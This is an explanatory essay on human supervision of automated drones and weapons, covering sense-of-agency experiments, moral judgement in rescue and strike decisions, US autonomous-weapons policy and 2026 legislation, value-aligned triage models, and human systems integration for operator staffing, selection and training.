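Even when a machine carries out an operator's intention well, she may not feel that she did it. Sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that some researchers attribute the out-of-the-loop problem described earlier to a loss of this sense. It also links the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and regret, though feeling responsible is different from being responsible.

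Researchers can measure people's sense of agency by asking how much control they felt, or by using an effect called intentional binding. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the gap between the two to be shorter than when something makes their finger move involuntarily. Many psychologists take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

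Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a flight simulation. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory but had no particular flying expertise. Each supervised an aircraft on a set route until another aircraft appeared in its path. Software always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied who or what did the rest:

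| Condition | Chooses new heading | Enters heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Software | Person | Person |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message and a sound indicated whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants then estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did this nine times in each condition, then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

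With each step up in automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. Condition 4 is hard to compare with the others because participants pressed nothing and had to time the delay from a light and a sound. Conditions 1 to 3 are more informative because they all ended with the same button press. People gave longer estimates when the software had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also entered it. Condition 3 closely resembles management by consent.

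The effect appeared only at the two longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

### Agency or causation?

Critics object that binding may reflect the perception of cause and effect in general, since a person can see that one event caused another without feeling that she caused either. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner reported that binding also occurred when people watched a machine press the button. If the critics are right, a short time estimate may mean only that a person sees a close causal link between two events. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, partly interprets the flight experiment this way, concluding that automation also weakened people's perception of the link between an action and its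 effect.

Berberian's team reply, in effect, that the two measures agreed. They correlated each participant's delay estimates and ratings across the four conditions, and the average correlation was −0.84. This doesn't answer the objection, because participants rated their causal involvement in the manoeuvre, from none to strong, so both measures could reflect causation. Each correlation also uses only four points, and any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

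Mental workload could also explain the result. People tend to judge time as passing faster when they are mentally busy, and participants who had just chosen and entered a heading had more to think about than those who had only pressed a button. The experiment did not separate this effect from agency or causation.

These objections don't undermine the ratings. People who approved the software's choice felt less like the cause of the outcome than people who made the choice themselves, even though nothing happened in either case until they pressed the button. An approval step therefore doesn't give an operator the same feeling of authorship as making the decision. The binding results show that automation also changed how people experienced the delay, but they don't explain why. Neither measure shows whether people with a weaker sense of agency supervise worse, a question the researchers left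 for later work.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when they acted themselves, which suggests that delegation itself weakens the sense of agency. In another experiment, people's sense of agency was stronger when they had more options to choose from. A designer might therefore offer the rescue operator three search plans to choose from instead of one to approve.

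*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* advises designers to balance assistance against the user's sense of agency, especially when a human supervisor will be held responsible for failures. But an operator can feel in control when she isn't. If all three plans send the drone to the meadow, choosing among them may make her feel more involved without making her more likely to find the hiker. A researcher could test her actual control by telling her halfway through the search that the hiker has been seen in the gullies and measuring how long she takes to get the drone there.

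## Values and moral responsibility

An operator can fully control a drone and still use it to do something wrong. Whether she does depends partly on her values, meaning what she considers right or worth protecting. Values differ from intentions. For example, a mountain-rescue operator may intend to find a missing hiker before dark but reject the fastest route because it would endanger campers.

### One raft and two swimmers

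Suppose a coastguard drone carries one inflatable raft, and its camera shows two people in the water, too far apart to share it. The software estimates their chances of survival:

| | Without the raft | With the raft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer who is waving | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Swimmer who has stopped moving | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Dropping the raft to the waving swimmer gives 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05 expected survivors, and dropping it to the still one gives 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, so a planner that maximises expected survivors chooses the waving swimmer. But the operator may think the person in greater danger has the stronger claim to the raft. If she gives a gain to that person more than 35 ÷ 30, or about 1.17, times as much weight, she should choose the still swimmer. A better camera would improve the estimates but would not determine what weight she should use.

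Her values affect more than this choice of goal. She has to rank harms, for instance when a falling raft might injure a surfer. She may set a limit, such as never flying low over a crowded beach, however much time it would save. If the harbour master orders the drone away to look for his missing yacht, she may refuse.

The same choices arise in war. Suppose a military drone is following a mortar team that has been shelling friendly soldiers, and the team stops beside a house where a family may be sheltering. Making the team run may be enough if the operator's goal is to stop the shelling, but she has to strike if her goal is to kill the team. She has to weigh the danger to the soldiers against the danger to the family. The law forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a commander orders such an attack, she should refuse.

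The coastguard operator can't save everyone, but the military operator would be killing people herself. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, so the expected number of survivors is less decisive in the military case.

### The case for a human decider

Many people who are happy to let software steer still want a person to decide when to kill. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some decisions need moral judgement.
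2. Machines lack it.
3. A supervising human supplies it.

The mortar case supports the first premise, because the operator cannot determine by measurement how much harm is "excessive". A government could reply that it will make the judgement in advance, for example by fixing the weight for the worse-off swimmer at 1.17 and loading that number into every rescue drone. People would still make a moral judgement, but in an office, with time to consult others. This could work well when cases resemble one another, but it works badly when something unforeseen happens. For instance, the waving swimmer might be waving the drone towards the other person.

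In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that weapons which select their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, objects to them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

The second premise can mean that machines choose badly. Ramos defends this version, writing that "AI computes; it does not judge." Draper and colleagues similarly claimed in 2006 that computers cannot judge consequences or grasp what information means in human terms. But this is partly a claim about performance, and better software could weaken it. An experiment described below found that language models can already make choices that fit a stated ethical principle. If a family is sheltering beside the target, the operator cares whether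 the choice is right, which is a separate question from whether the software understood it.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair if neither could predict or control what the weapon did, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Software that makes better choices doesn't solve this problem. Moral responsibility, which means being a fair target for praise or blame, normally requires both control and some knowledge of what one is doing, so a human supervisor solves the problem only if she has real control.

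### Can a busy supervisor supply moral judgement?

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose an operator supervises ten armed drones, and each requests her approval for a strike once every five minutes. If she needs two minutes to weigh up a strike properly, she can judge only a quarter of them. Under management by consent, the rest wait, and her commanders will probably press her to go faster. Under management by exception, the rest go ahead without human judgement. To judge every strike, she could supervise at most two drones, which would leave her one minute in every five for everything else.

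More time helps an approver only if she has information that the machine lacks. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile attack on an Iranian school that killed 175 people, mostly young girls, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, selected the school because of old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, an approver who saw only the old information could not have corrected it by caring more about civilians. The hotline screeners described earlier caught some of their software's errors, but they could also consider what the caller had said.

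Ramos's own experience shows the same difficulty without any AI. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He now thinks that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a human. His story is good evidence that humans can take responsibility for such decisions, but poor evidence that they will make them correctly.

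*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. The third premise is plausible for an operator who has watched one house for an hour and can refuse a strike without harming her career, but it is false for one who clears ten requests every five minutes, even if her name is on each decision.

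### Would machines follow the law more consistently?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin disputes that having a human decide makes war more humane. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot can hold fire when a target is uncertain because it has no need to protect itself, and that it doesn't act out of fear, anger or revenge.

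Arkin relied partly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by an army mental health team. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so as those with low levels.

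He also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against a list of constraints before the weapon can fire. It allows an attack only if no constraint prohibits it and the robot's orders require it. In one simulation based on a real event, a drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries.

The governor shows that software can enforce a rule once it has the relevant facts. In the cemetery example, the designers supplied those facts. It is much harder to recognise that armed men are surrendering, or that a family is hiding in a house, than to check a list. Deciding what harm is excessive is also much harder. Arkin accepted that such problems were unsolved and later supported a moratorium on these weapons until they met international standards.

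His comparison is also less favourable to machines when the alternative is a remote operator. Unlike the troops in the survey, a drone operator in Nevada is not in danger, so she already has less reason to shoot first out of fear, though she may still be angry or exhausted.

Consistency can also be a disadvantage. Suppose 100 crews each have a 2% chance of mistaking a certain kind of ambulance for a military truck. If their mistakes are independent, about two crews will attack an ambulance. If one program controls all 100 drones and has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that causes this mistake, the expected number of attacks is the same, but if the flaw exists, all 100 drones will attack. However, engineers can correct a software flaw in every drone at once, which an army cannot do with anger in its crews.

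Arkin's argument refutes the view that a human is always the more humane choice, but it doesn't show that today's machines are better. That would require comparing trained operators and software on the same realistic cases, including cases the designers hadn't prepared for. If Sparrow is right about responsibility, even better results from the software would not settle the matter.

### The moral buffer

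Operators see the world through an interface, which may affect their judgment. In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), Mary Cummings, who led the boredom study described earlier, warned that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the consequences of their actions. This is partly because a symbol on a map arouses less feeling than a person. The machine's apparent authority also contributes. Operators who see the computer as having made the decision may feel less accountable for it, and that may make automation bias worse.

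Cummings drew on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", an actor who received none. The share of volunteers who continued to the highest level was 65% when the learner was in another room, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. The results show that distance can make it easier to obey an order to harm someone. But no software was involved in the volunteers' decisions, so the experiments did not test the effect of a machine's authority.

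A later experiment, reported in *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), came closer to remote warfare. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked people to operate a machine that they believed was killing ladybirds. Participants chose to kill more ladybirds when they worked over a video link than when they were in the room with the machine. But few people feel about ladybirds as they do about humans, so an air force can't use the size of this effect to predict how remoteness would affect its operators.

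In the flight experiment on sense of agency described earlier, people who only approved the software's choice felt less like the cause of the result than people who chose for themselves. This fits Cummings's account, but the researchers did not test whether the people who only approved also acted with less care for others.

The experience of drone crews is the best evidence against a simple version of the idea that distance acts as a moral buffer. Their screens show them too much to be a good buffer, and what a display shows probably matters more than how far away the events are. Draper and colleagues quote a senior British air officer, Sir Brian Burridge, who feared that robotic warfare would reduce "emotional connectivity with the battlespace" and objected even to human control of combat drones from ten time zones away. Yet a crew that has watched a family for a week may have plenty of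 that connection.

Removing the buffer may therefore protect civilians but harm the operator, including by raising the risk of moral injury. The timing of what the operator sees could reduce this conflict. A live picture of who is near the target can change the operator's decision if it appears before the strike, while a replay of the deaths comes too late to do so. Somebody may still need to study the replay to learn who was hit. A commander could give that job to another analyst, which would spare the operator but might also restore the buffer. Nobody appears to have tested which arrangement is better.

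### The moral crumple zone

An operator may also receive more blame than her limited control over a system justifies. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

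Elish's evidence comes from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. But a light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, which stalled and crashed. They had little practice flying by hand at that height because the automation normally did it.

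These cases show how blame can fall on the last person to touch the controls, but not how often it does, since Elish selected them to illustrate the idea. Experiments partly support it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes. When only the driver or only the car made a mistake, people blamed whichever had made it. When both did, people blamed the car less, so a human mistake can draw attention away from a mechanical one.

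Both the operator and Uber made mistakes before the Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg while its operator was looking down. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency.

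The prosecution only partly fits Elish's idea. The operator had some control, since an attentive driver could have prevented the collision, and it is fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road. But Uber also had control, and for much longer. Its decisions about staffing, monitoring and braking affected every car in the programme, not just hers. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and suspended its tests, but the operator was the only person convicted.

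The case of the Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand is closer to a pure moral crumple zone, in which an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The officer apparently did not realise that his order would launch a missile. To decide whether blaming an operator is fair, an investigator can ask what the operator could have known and done in the time available, and then ask the same about the people who designed the operator's job.

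### What the US directive requires

American policy on autonomous weapons relies on human judgement but does not specify exactly when a person must exercise it. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in November 2012, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

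The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that no single level of judgement suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. A ship's crew could therefore comply with the directive while using a defensive gun that, once activated, shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

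The directive is thus compatible with management by consent, management by exception and, in principle, no supervision after launch. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Legislators have drafted a requirement, listed in the policy database AGORA, that the Secretary tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

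The executive branch can rewrite the directive because it is a department policy, not a statute. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report. Congressional Democrats worried that the update would weaken human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so this account describes the 2023 version.

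### The 2026 bills

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make human judgement a legal requirement through its annual defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1653 is titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the committee kept the directive's phrase and added conditions. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, with a fail-safe for returning to manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The committee also wanted a record of failures and near misses, and a ban on using the technology for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

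These conditions would give an operator some of what she needs to exercise judgement. However, the Arms Control Association's summary mentions no limit on how many systems one person may supervise and no minimum time for a decision. An operator with ten drones could have every control on the list but no time to use them. The committee also gave the job of checking the systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

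Several members of Congress introduced their own bills. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon until the head of that testing office certified that the weapon allowed "ultimate human responsibility". The office would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update. The committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its own.

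The *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, calls for accountable individuals and a clear chain of command for each system. It also covers software that only recommends or prioritises targets. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make any use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems subject to human command responsibility, with some exceptions. Naming a responsible person prevents everyone from blaming the machine. But if the law doesn't also ensure that this person has the time and information to decide, it creates a "moral crumple zone", in which she is blamed for failures she had little control over.

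The Senate committee's provisions had not become law by 8 December 2026. On that day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated compromise between their committee's bill and the version the House had passed on 22 July. The House version included its own instructions to update policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The committee's announcement doesn't mention human oversight, so it is unclear whether section 1653 survived the negotiations. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed final votes and the president's signature.

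### Giving a machine someone's values

In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme to study how to give software some human judgement. It deals with battlefield triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there are too many casualties for the available medics. Experts often disagree about such choices, so engineers can't score an algorithm against one correct answer.

DARPA's approach is to measure the attributes that distinguish one trusted decision-maker from another, and then align an algorithm with them. For example, one medic may take more risks than another, or follow protocol more closely. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, described a test in which triage professionals would see decisions without knowing whether a human, an aligned algorithm or an ordinary algorithm had made them. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

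Brian Hu and colleagues at the software company Kitware, who worked on the programme, published early results in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that people's own conduct affects what they deserve. In a scenario about moral desert, a medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and his victim. The researchers described an attribute to a language model and asked it to choose as someone high or low in that attribute would.

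The models' choices moved towards the requested attribute without any extra training. The researchers improved the results by asking for several answers, including some from the opposite point of view, which counted against the options they chose. The models date from 2023, and newer ones can probably follow such instructions more accurately. But the scenarios were short written questions with a few set answers, and a drone over a real explosion would first have to work out who was hurt and how badly.

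The results also show that a model can follow a value, but they do not show that the value is right. The same method makes a model more or less fair on request. This flexibility is useful if operators legitimately differ, but somebody must decide what to request.

In the *Washington Post* in 2022, the philosopher Peter Asaro asked whether badly injured civilians should get lower priority than soldiers when an explosion hurts both. A machine will not produce an answer to that question unless the military programs one in. DARPA's test, which measures willingness to delegate to an algorithm, doesn't settle the question either. A medic who puts soldiers first will probably prefer to delegate to an algorithm that does the same. Her willingness to delegate shows that the algorithm matches her values, but the test doesn't take the civilians' views into account.

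Human medics and operators already impose their values on people who didn't choose them. One coastguard operator might send the raft to a waving swimmer, while the next operator on shift might send it to a motionless one. Loading one operator's weight into every drone would remove this inconsistency by applying that person's values along the whole coast. But a coastguard can publish the weight of 1.17, unlike an operator's private judgement, so the people who swim there can argue about it before anyone is in the water.

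## How human systems integration treats the operator

A coastguard that has published its values must still build a station where operators can act on them. It must decide how many drones each operator supervises, whom to hire, how long to train recruits and what the screens show. Human systems integration (HSI) is meant to ensure that an organisation makes these decisions together and early.

HSI is broader than human factors engineering, which fits displays, controls and tasks to what people can see, remember and do. If the coastguard operator keeps missing a low-battery warning, a human factors engineer might enlarge it or add a sound. An HSI practitioner would also consider putting a second person on the shift, recruiting people who cope better with several tasks, changing the training, or having the drone fly home by itself.

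Engineers used to leave most such problems to training. According to SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online reference for systems engineers, most projects centred on the technology and produced systems that were hard to use and expensive to staff. The US Army was among the first to respond, with its MANPRINT programme in 1986. Other armed forces and civilian agencies later adopted the approach.

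### The seven domains

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, sets out its HSI policy in Instruction 5000.95. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its official list of policies, still showed the original version of 1 April 2022 in September 2026, with no changes. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page takes seven domains from that instruction. For a coastguard station with four drones, they raise questions like these:

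| Domain | Question for the station |
|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Can the operator see at once which drone needs help? |
| Manpower | How many people does each shift need? |
| Personnel | What abilities and experience must they have? |
| Training | What must they learn, and how often must they practise it? |
| Safety and occupational health | Could the work injure them or make them ill? |
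| Force protection and survivability | What protects them if somebody attacks the station? |
| Habitability | Are the living and working conditions good enough? |

A decision in one domain affects the others. If each shift has one operator instead of two, the alarms have to be clearer and the recruits more capable. HSI practitioners are supposed to find these connections before the specialists settle on separate answers.

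### From concept to operation

Suppose the coastguard wants to keep four drones in the air day and night. At the concept stage, it needs to know what work would be left for people. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018), by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five experienced people in each role. For an operator, a shift leader and a technician, that means at least nine interviews. The interviewers ask about routine work and about past surprises and improvisations. An operator might recall that she always sent the drones out in pairs in fog, a practice nobody had written down.

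The coastguard then writes these findings into the contract as requirements. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists what a contractor on a US defence project should do about HSI from design to disposal. Buyers can tailor the list, because a small drone station doesn't need the same analysis as a warship.

Next, the contractor builds a rough prototype and tests it with operators. Suppose they handle an alarm from one drone in 20 seconds but need 70 seconds when two drones raise alarms together. The designers could rank the alarms or make a drone circle safely while it waits. The coastguard could instead give each operator only two drones, or keep four and train operators to handle two alarms at once.

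These last two options show how a trade-off works. Keeping one seat occupied all year takes 8,760 hours. If each operator spends 1,460 hours a year on watch, a seat needs six people and two seats need twelve. A single seat with four drones would seem to need only six. But if its operator rests for half an hour after every two hours, she watches for only 80% of her shift, and the roster grows to 7.5, or eight in practice. (With two seats, the operators can cover for each other when the sea is quiet.) If a third of the staff leave each year, the options compare like this:

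| | Two operators with two drones each | One operator with four drones |
|---|---|---|
| People on the roster | 12 | 8 |
| Training for each new operator | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Training for all new operators, per year | 24 weeks | 43 weeks |
| People at the screens in a storm | 2 | 1 |

The service saves four salaries in exchange for 19 extra weeks of training a year, but the last row shows the drawback. Training can teach an operator which emergency to handle first, but she still can't handle two at once. A manager who looked only at the staffing budget would probably miss this. A sensible compromise might be one operator in calm weather and a second on call.

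Before the station opens, coastguard crews should test the finished version on full night shifts, with radio calls and bad weather. The engineers who built it are poor substitutes because they already know what every symbol means.

HSI continues once the station is in use. If half the operators leave each year instead of a third, the annual training load rises from 43 weeks to 64 and much of the benefit is lost. A software update can also change how the drones behave and make some of the earlier training wrong.

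### Who looks after each dimension?

The domains are named after things that managers can change, such as staffing and training, so none of them corresponds neatly to a part of the mind. Most of the human dimensions in supervision still fit somewhere:

| Dimension | Main domains | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and workload | Human factors engineering, manpower | Clearer alarms, a second operator |
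| Ability | Personnel | Selection tests |
| Judgement | Training, human factors engineering | Practice with rare failures |
| Trust | Human factors engineering, training | Warnings about where the drone is unreliable |
| Feeling | Safety and occupational health, personnel | Care after a death, relief from duty |
| Motivation | None | Feedback on careful watching |
| Intention | None | A display of the planner's goals |
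| Values | None | Time and authority to refuse |

Dividing responsibility for an operator's feelings among specialists can cause trouble. After an operator watches somebody drown, an occupational health specialist wants her to report her distress so she can get treatment. A personnel manager may want to know whether she is still fit for the job. If she could lose her job for reporting distress, she has a reason to stay silent and may go untreated.

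The last three rows amount to a claim that motivation, intention and values have no clear owner. Published guidance supports only part of it.

MITRE's guide does cover intention. McDermott and colleagues sort their requirements into ten themes, including calibrated trust, directing attention and "directability", meaning that people can easily redirect the machine. The "common ground" theme says that people and machines should share their beliefs, assumptions and intentions. More detailed requirements cover communicating goals and showing what the automation intends. An engineer using this guide for the mountain-rescue drone described earlier would have good reason to ask whether its planner had information that the operator wanted to find the hiker before dark.

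The guide covers values less fully. It makes people "ultimately accountable for system performance" and concludes that they must be able to stop or override the machine. It also lets them set constraints, which could include a ban on flying low over a crowded beach. But none of the ten themes covers which limits are right, or whether an operator can refuse an order. Directive 3000.09 covers part of that question for American weapons programmes.

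Motivation is the clearest gap, with no theme of its own in MITRE's guide. Habitability comes closest to covering it, since it deals with living and working conditions partly because they affect morale. NASA's HSI handbook, which has its own set of domains, also connects habitability with morale. Comfortable, quiet quarters may keep operators in the job, but they won't make them search an empty sea more carefully during a night shift.

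Arguably, motivation doesn't need its own domain, since attention has none either. Attention is addressed because engineers have established ways to design for it and test it, and a motivation domain without such methods would accomplish little. It would be more practical to write a requirement about motivation and make a named person responsible for meeting it.

### A requirement for staying engaged

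"The operator stays engaged" is not a usable requirement because nobody could show that a station had failed it. A testable version needs a measure, a condition and a threshold:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of simulated swimmers that the operator reports within 60 seconds |
| Condition | Last two hours of an eight-hour night shift, four drones, calm sea |
| Threshold | At least 90% |

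The conditions under which operators are tested matter most, because passing a lively half-hour demonstration shows almost nothing about how an operator will perform at the end of a dull night. Testers should also choose swimmers that rested operators nearly always find. Otherwise, they could blame boredom for a miss caused by a poor camera.

The threshold determines how much testing the coastguard has to pay for. If operators found only 90% of swimmers, they would find 29 in a row 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A run of 29 without a miss is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. If the testers want the same confidence but allow one miss, they need 46 swimmers.

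The testers can't show an operator all 29 swimmers in one night, because a swimmer every four minutes would keep anybody awake. Showing one per night at an unpredictable time takes 29 nights, or 232 hours. Lowering the threshold to 80% cuts this to 14 nights. The testers also need to spread the nights over several operators, because a single operator might be unusually conscientious. A programme manager short of money will be tempted to replace these tests with a one-hour trial followed by a questionnaire.

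The requirement measures the result that engagement is meant to produce, not engagement itself. A miserable operator could pass by forcing herself to concentrate and then resign a month later, so the coastguard should also ask operators how they feel and count how many leave. But the requirement has the advantage that the contractor can choose how to meet it, for example with shorter watches, a second operator or regular feedback. A detector that found swimmers reliably and sounded an alarm would also meet it, even if the operator was bored.

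Intention can have a similar requirement. In the earlier test, where the operator learns mid-search that the hiker is elsewhere, she might have two minutes to redirect the drone. For values, a requirement can secure only the conditions for a good decision, such as letting the operator see who is near a target and giving her two minutes to answer.

### Selecting and training operators

A station with eight operators depends more on each one than a station with twelve does, so operator selection matters more. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined earlier studies for the US Air Force Research Laboratory to identify which traits predict performance. They excluded studies in which people flew a drone by remote control without help from automation.

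Spatial ability, such as turning a shape around in one's mind, had the strongest correlation with performance alongside automation, at 0.52. Working memory, which holds and processes information during a task, came next at 0.43. The researchers also examined tests of monitoring and of multitasking, since supervisors do both:

| Trait | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
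| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attentional control (shifting and holding attention) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Brady and colleagues suggest using working memory to select operators, partly because the military probably already has tests for it. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted monitoring (0.40) and multitasking (0.42) even better, but they found no studies relating it to performance with automation.

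A correlation of 0.43 is useful for selection but would still lead to many mistakes. If scores are normally distributed, a person in the top half for working memory has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. For conscientiousness, the chance is about 58%. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because an air force has already rejected applicants with low general ability, so those who remain differ less.

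The personality figures are less certain. Few studies have examined personality and performance with automation, and the 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.08 to 0.42. Many researchers also used very short personality questionnaires, which tend to hide real relationships. One correlation appears to have the wrong sign and should be checked before anyone uses it in hiring. The report gives a correlation of +0.31 between proneness to boredom and performance, which would mean that easily bored people did better, but then explains the result by their difficulty in staying vigilant.

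The change of sign for conscientiousness is more interesting, though −0.07 is tiny. A careful person may watch an empty sea well but spend too long on details when four drones need attention. In one of the studies reviewed, conscientious people relied less on automation under high workload and performed worse. Brady and colleagues think training could correct this by teaching people where the automation helps. The same coastguard operator works both calm nights and storms, so a test that selects people for one kind of shift could pick the wrong person for the other.

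Frequent video-game players also performed better with automation (0.30), but this doesn't mean games are good training. A later meta-analysis found no evidence that playing improves cognitive ability. Players may already have had useful abilities or liked such tasks.

Training has to give operators experience that the job provides too rarely. If a drone makes one serious error in 100 hours, an operator who works 1,460 hours a year encounters about 15, and perhaps only one of the most dangerous kind. In a simulator she can practise that kind ten times in a day. But she may then expect errors far more often than they occur and overrule a drone that is usually right, so her instructors also need to teach her the true error rates.

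### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers grade new hardware on a nine-point scale of technology readiness that NASA developed. A drone might reach level 8 because it flies well, although nobody has checked whether one person can supervise four of them. Human Readiness Levels were designed to expose that gap. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published them as an American national standard, ANSI/HFES 400, in 2021, and the US defence department has since adopted it. In simplified form, the levels would apply to the coastguard station like this:

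| Level | What the developers have done | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered basic facts about human performance | Read studies of people supervising several vehicles |
| 2 | Defined concepts and guidelines centred on people | Sketched the operator's job |
| 3 | Set requirements for human performance | Written the 90% requirement |
| 4 | Completed models, tests of single tasks and trade-off studies | Compared rosters of eight and twelve |
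| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Tried the alarms on operators |
| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a realistic setting | Run full night shifts in a simulator |
| 7 | Tested it with typical users in the real environment | Had coastguard crews fly drones offshore |
| 8 | Tested and approved the finished system in missions | Repeated this with the final software on patrol |
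| 9 | Used it successfully across the full range of operations and monitored people's performance | Tracked missed targets through a winter of storms |

A manager can easily compare the two scales. If the hardware is at level 8 and human readiness is at level 4, the coastguard is about to buy a station whose staffing has only been planned.

The levels record how far the developers have tested the design, and the result depends on what they chose to test. A contractor could reach level 6 with realistic simulations that each last half an hour, too short for operators to get bored. If the requirements written at level 3 leave out motivation, a station can reach level 9 without anybody having tested for it, although the monitoring at that level might eventually reveal the problem.

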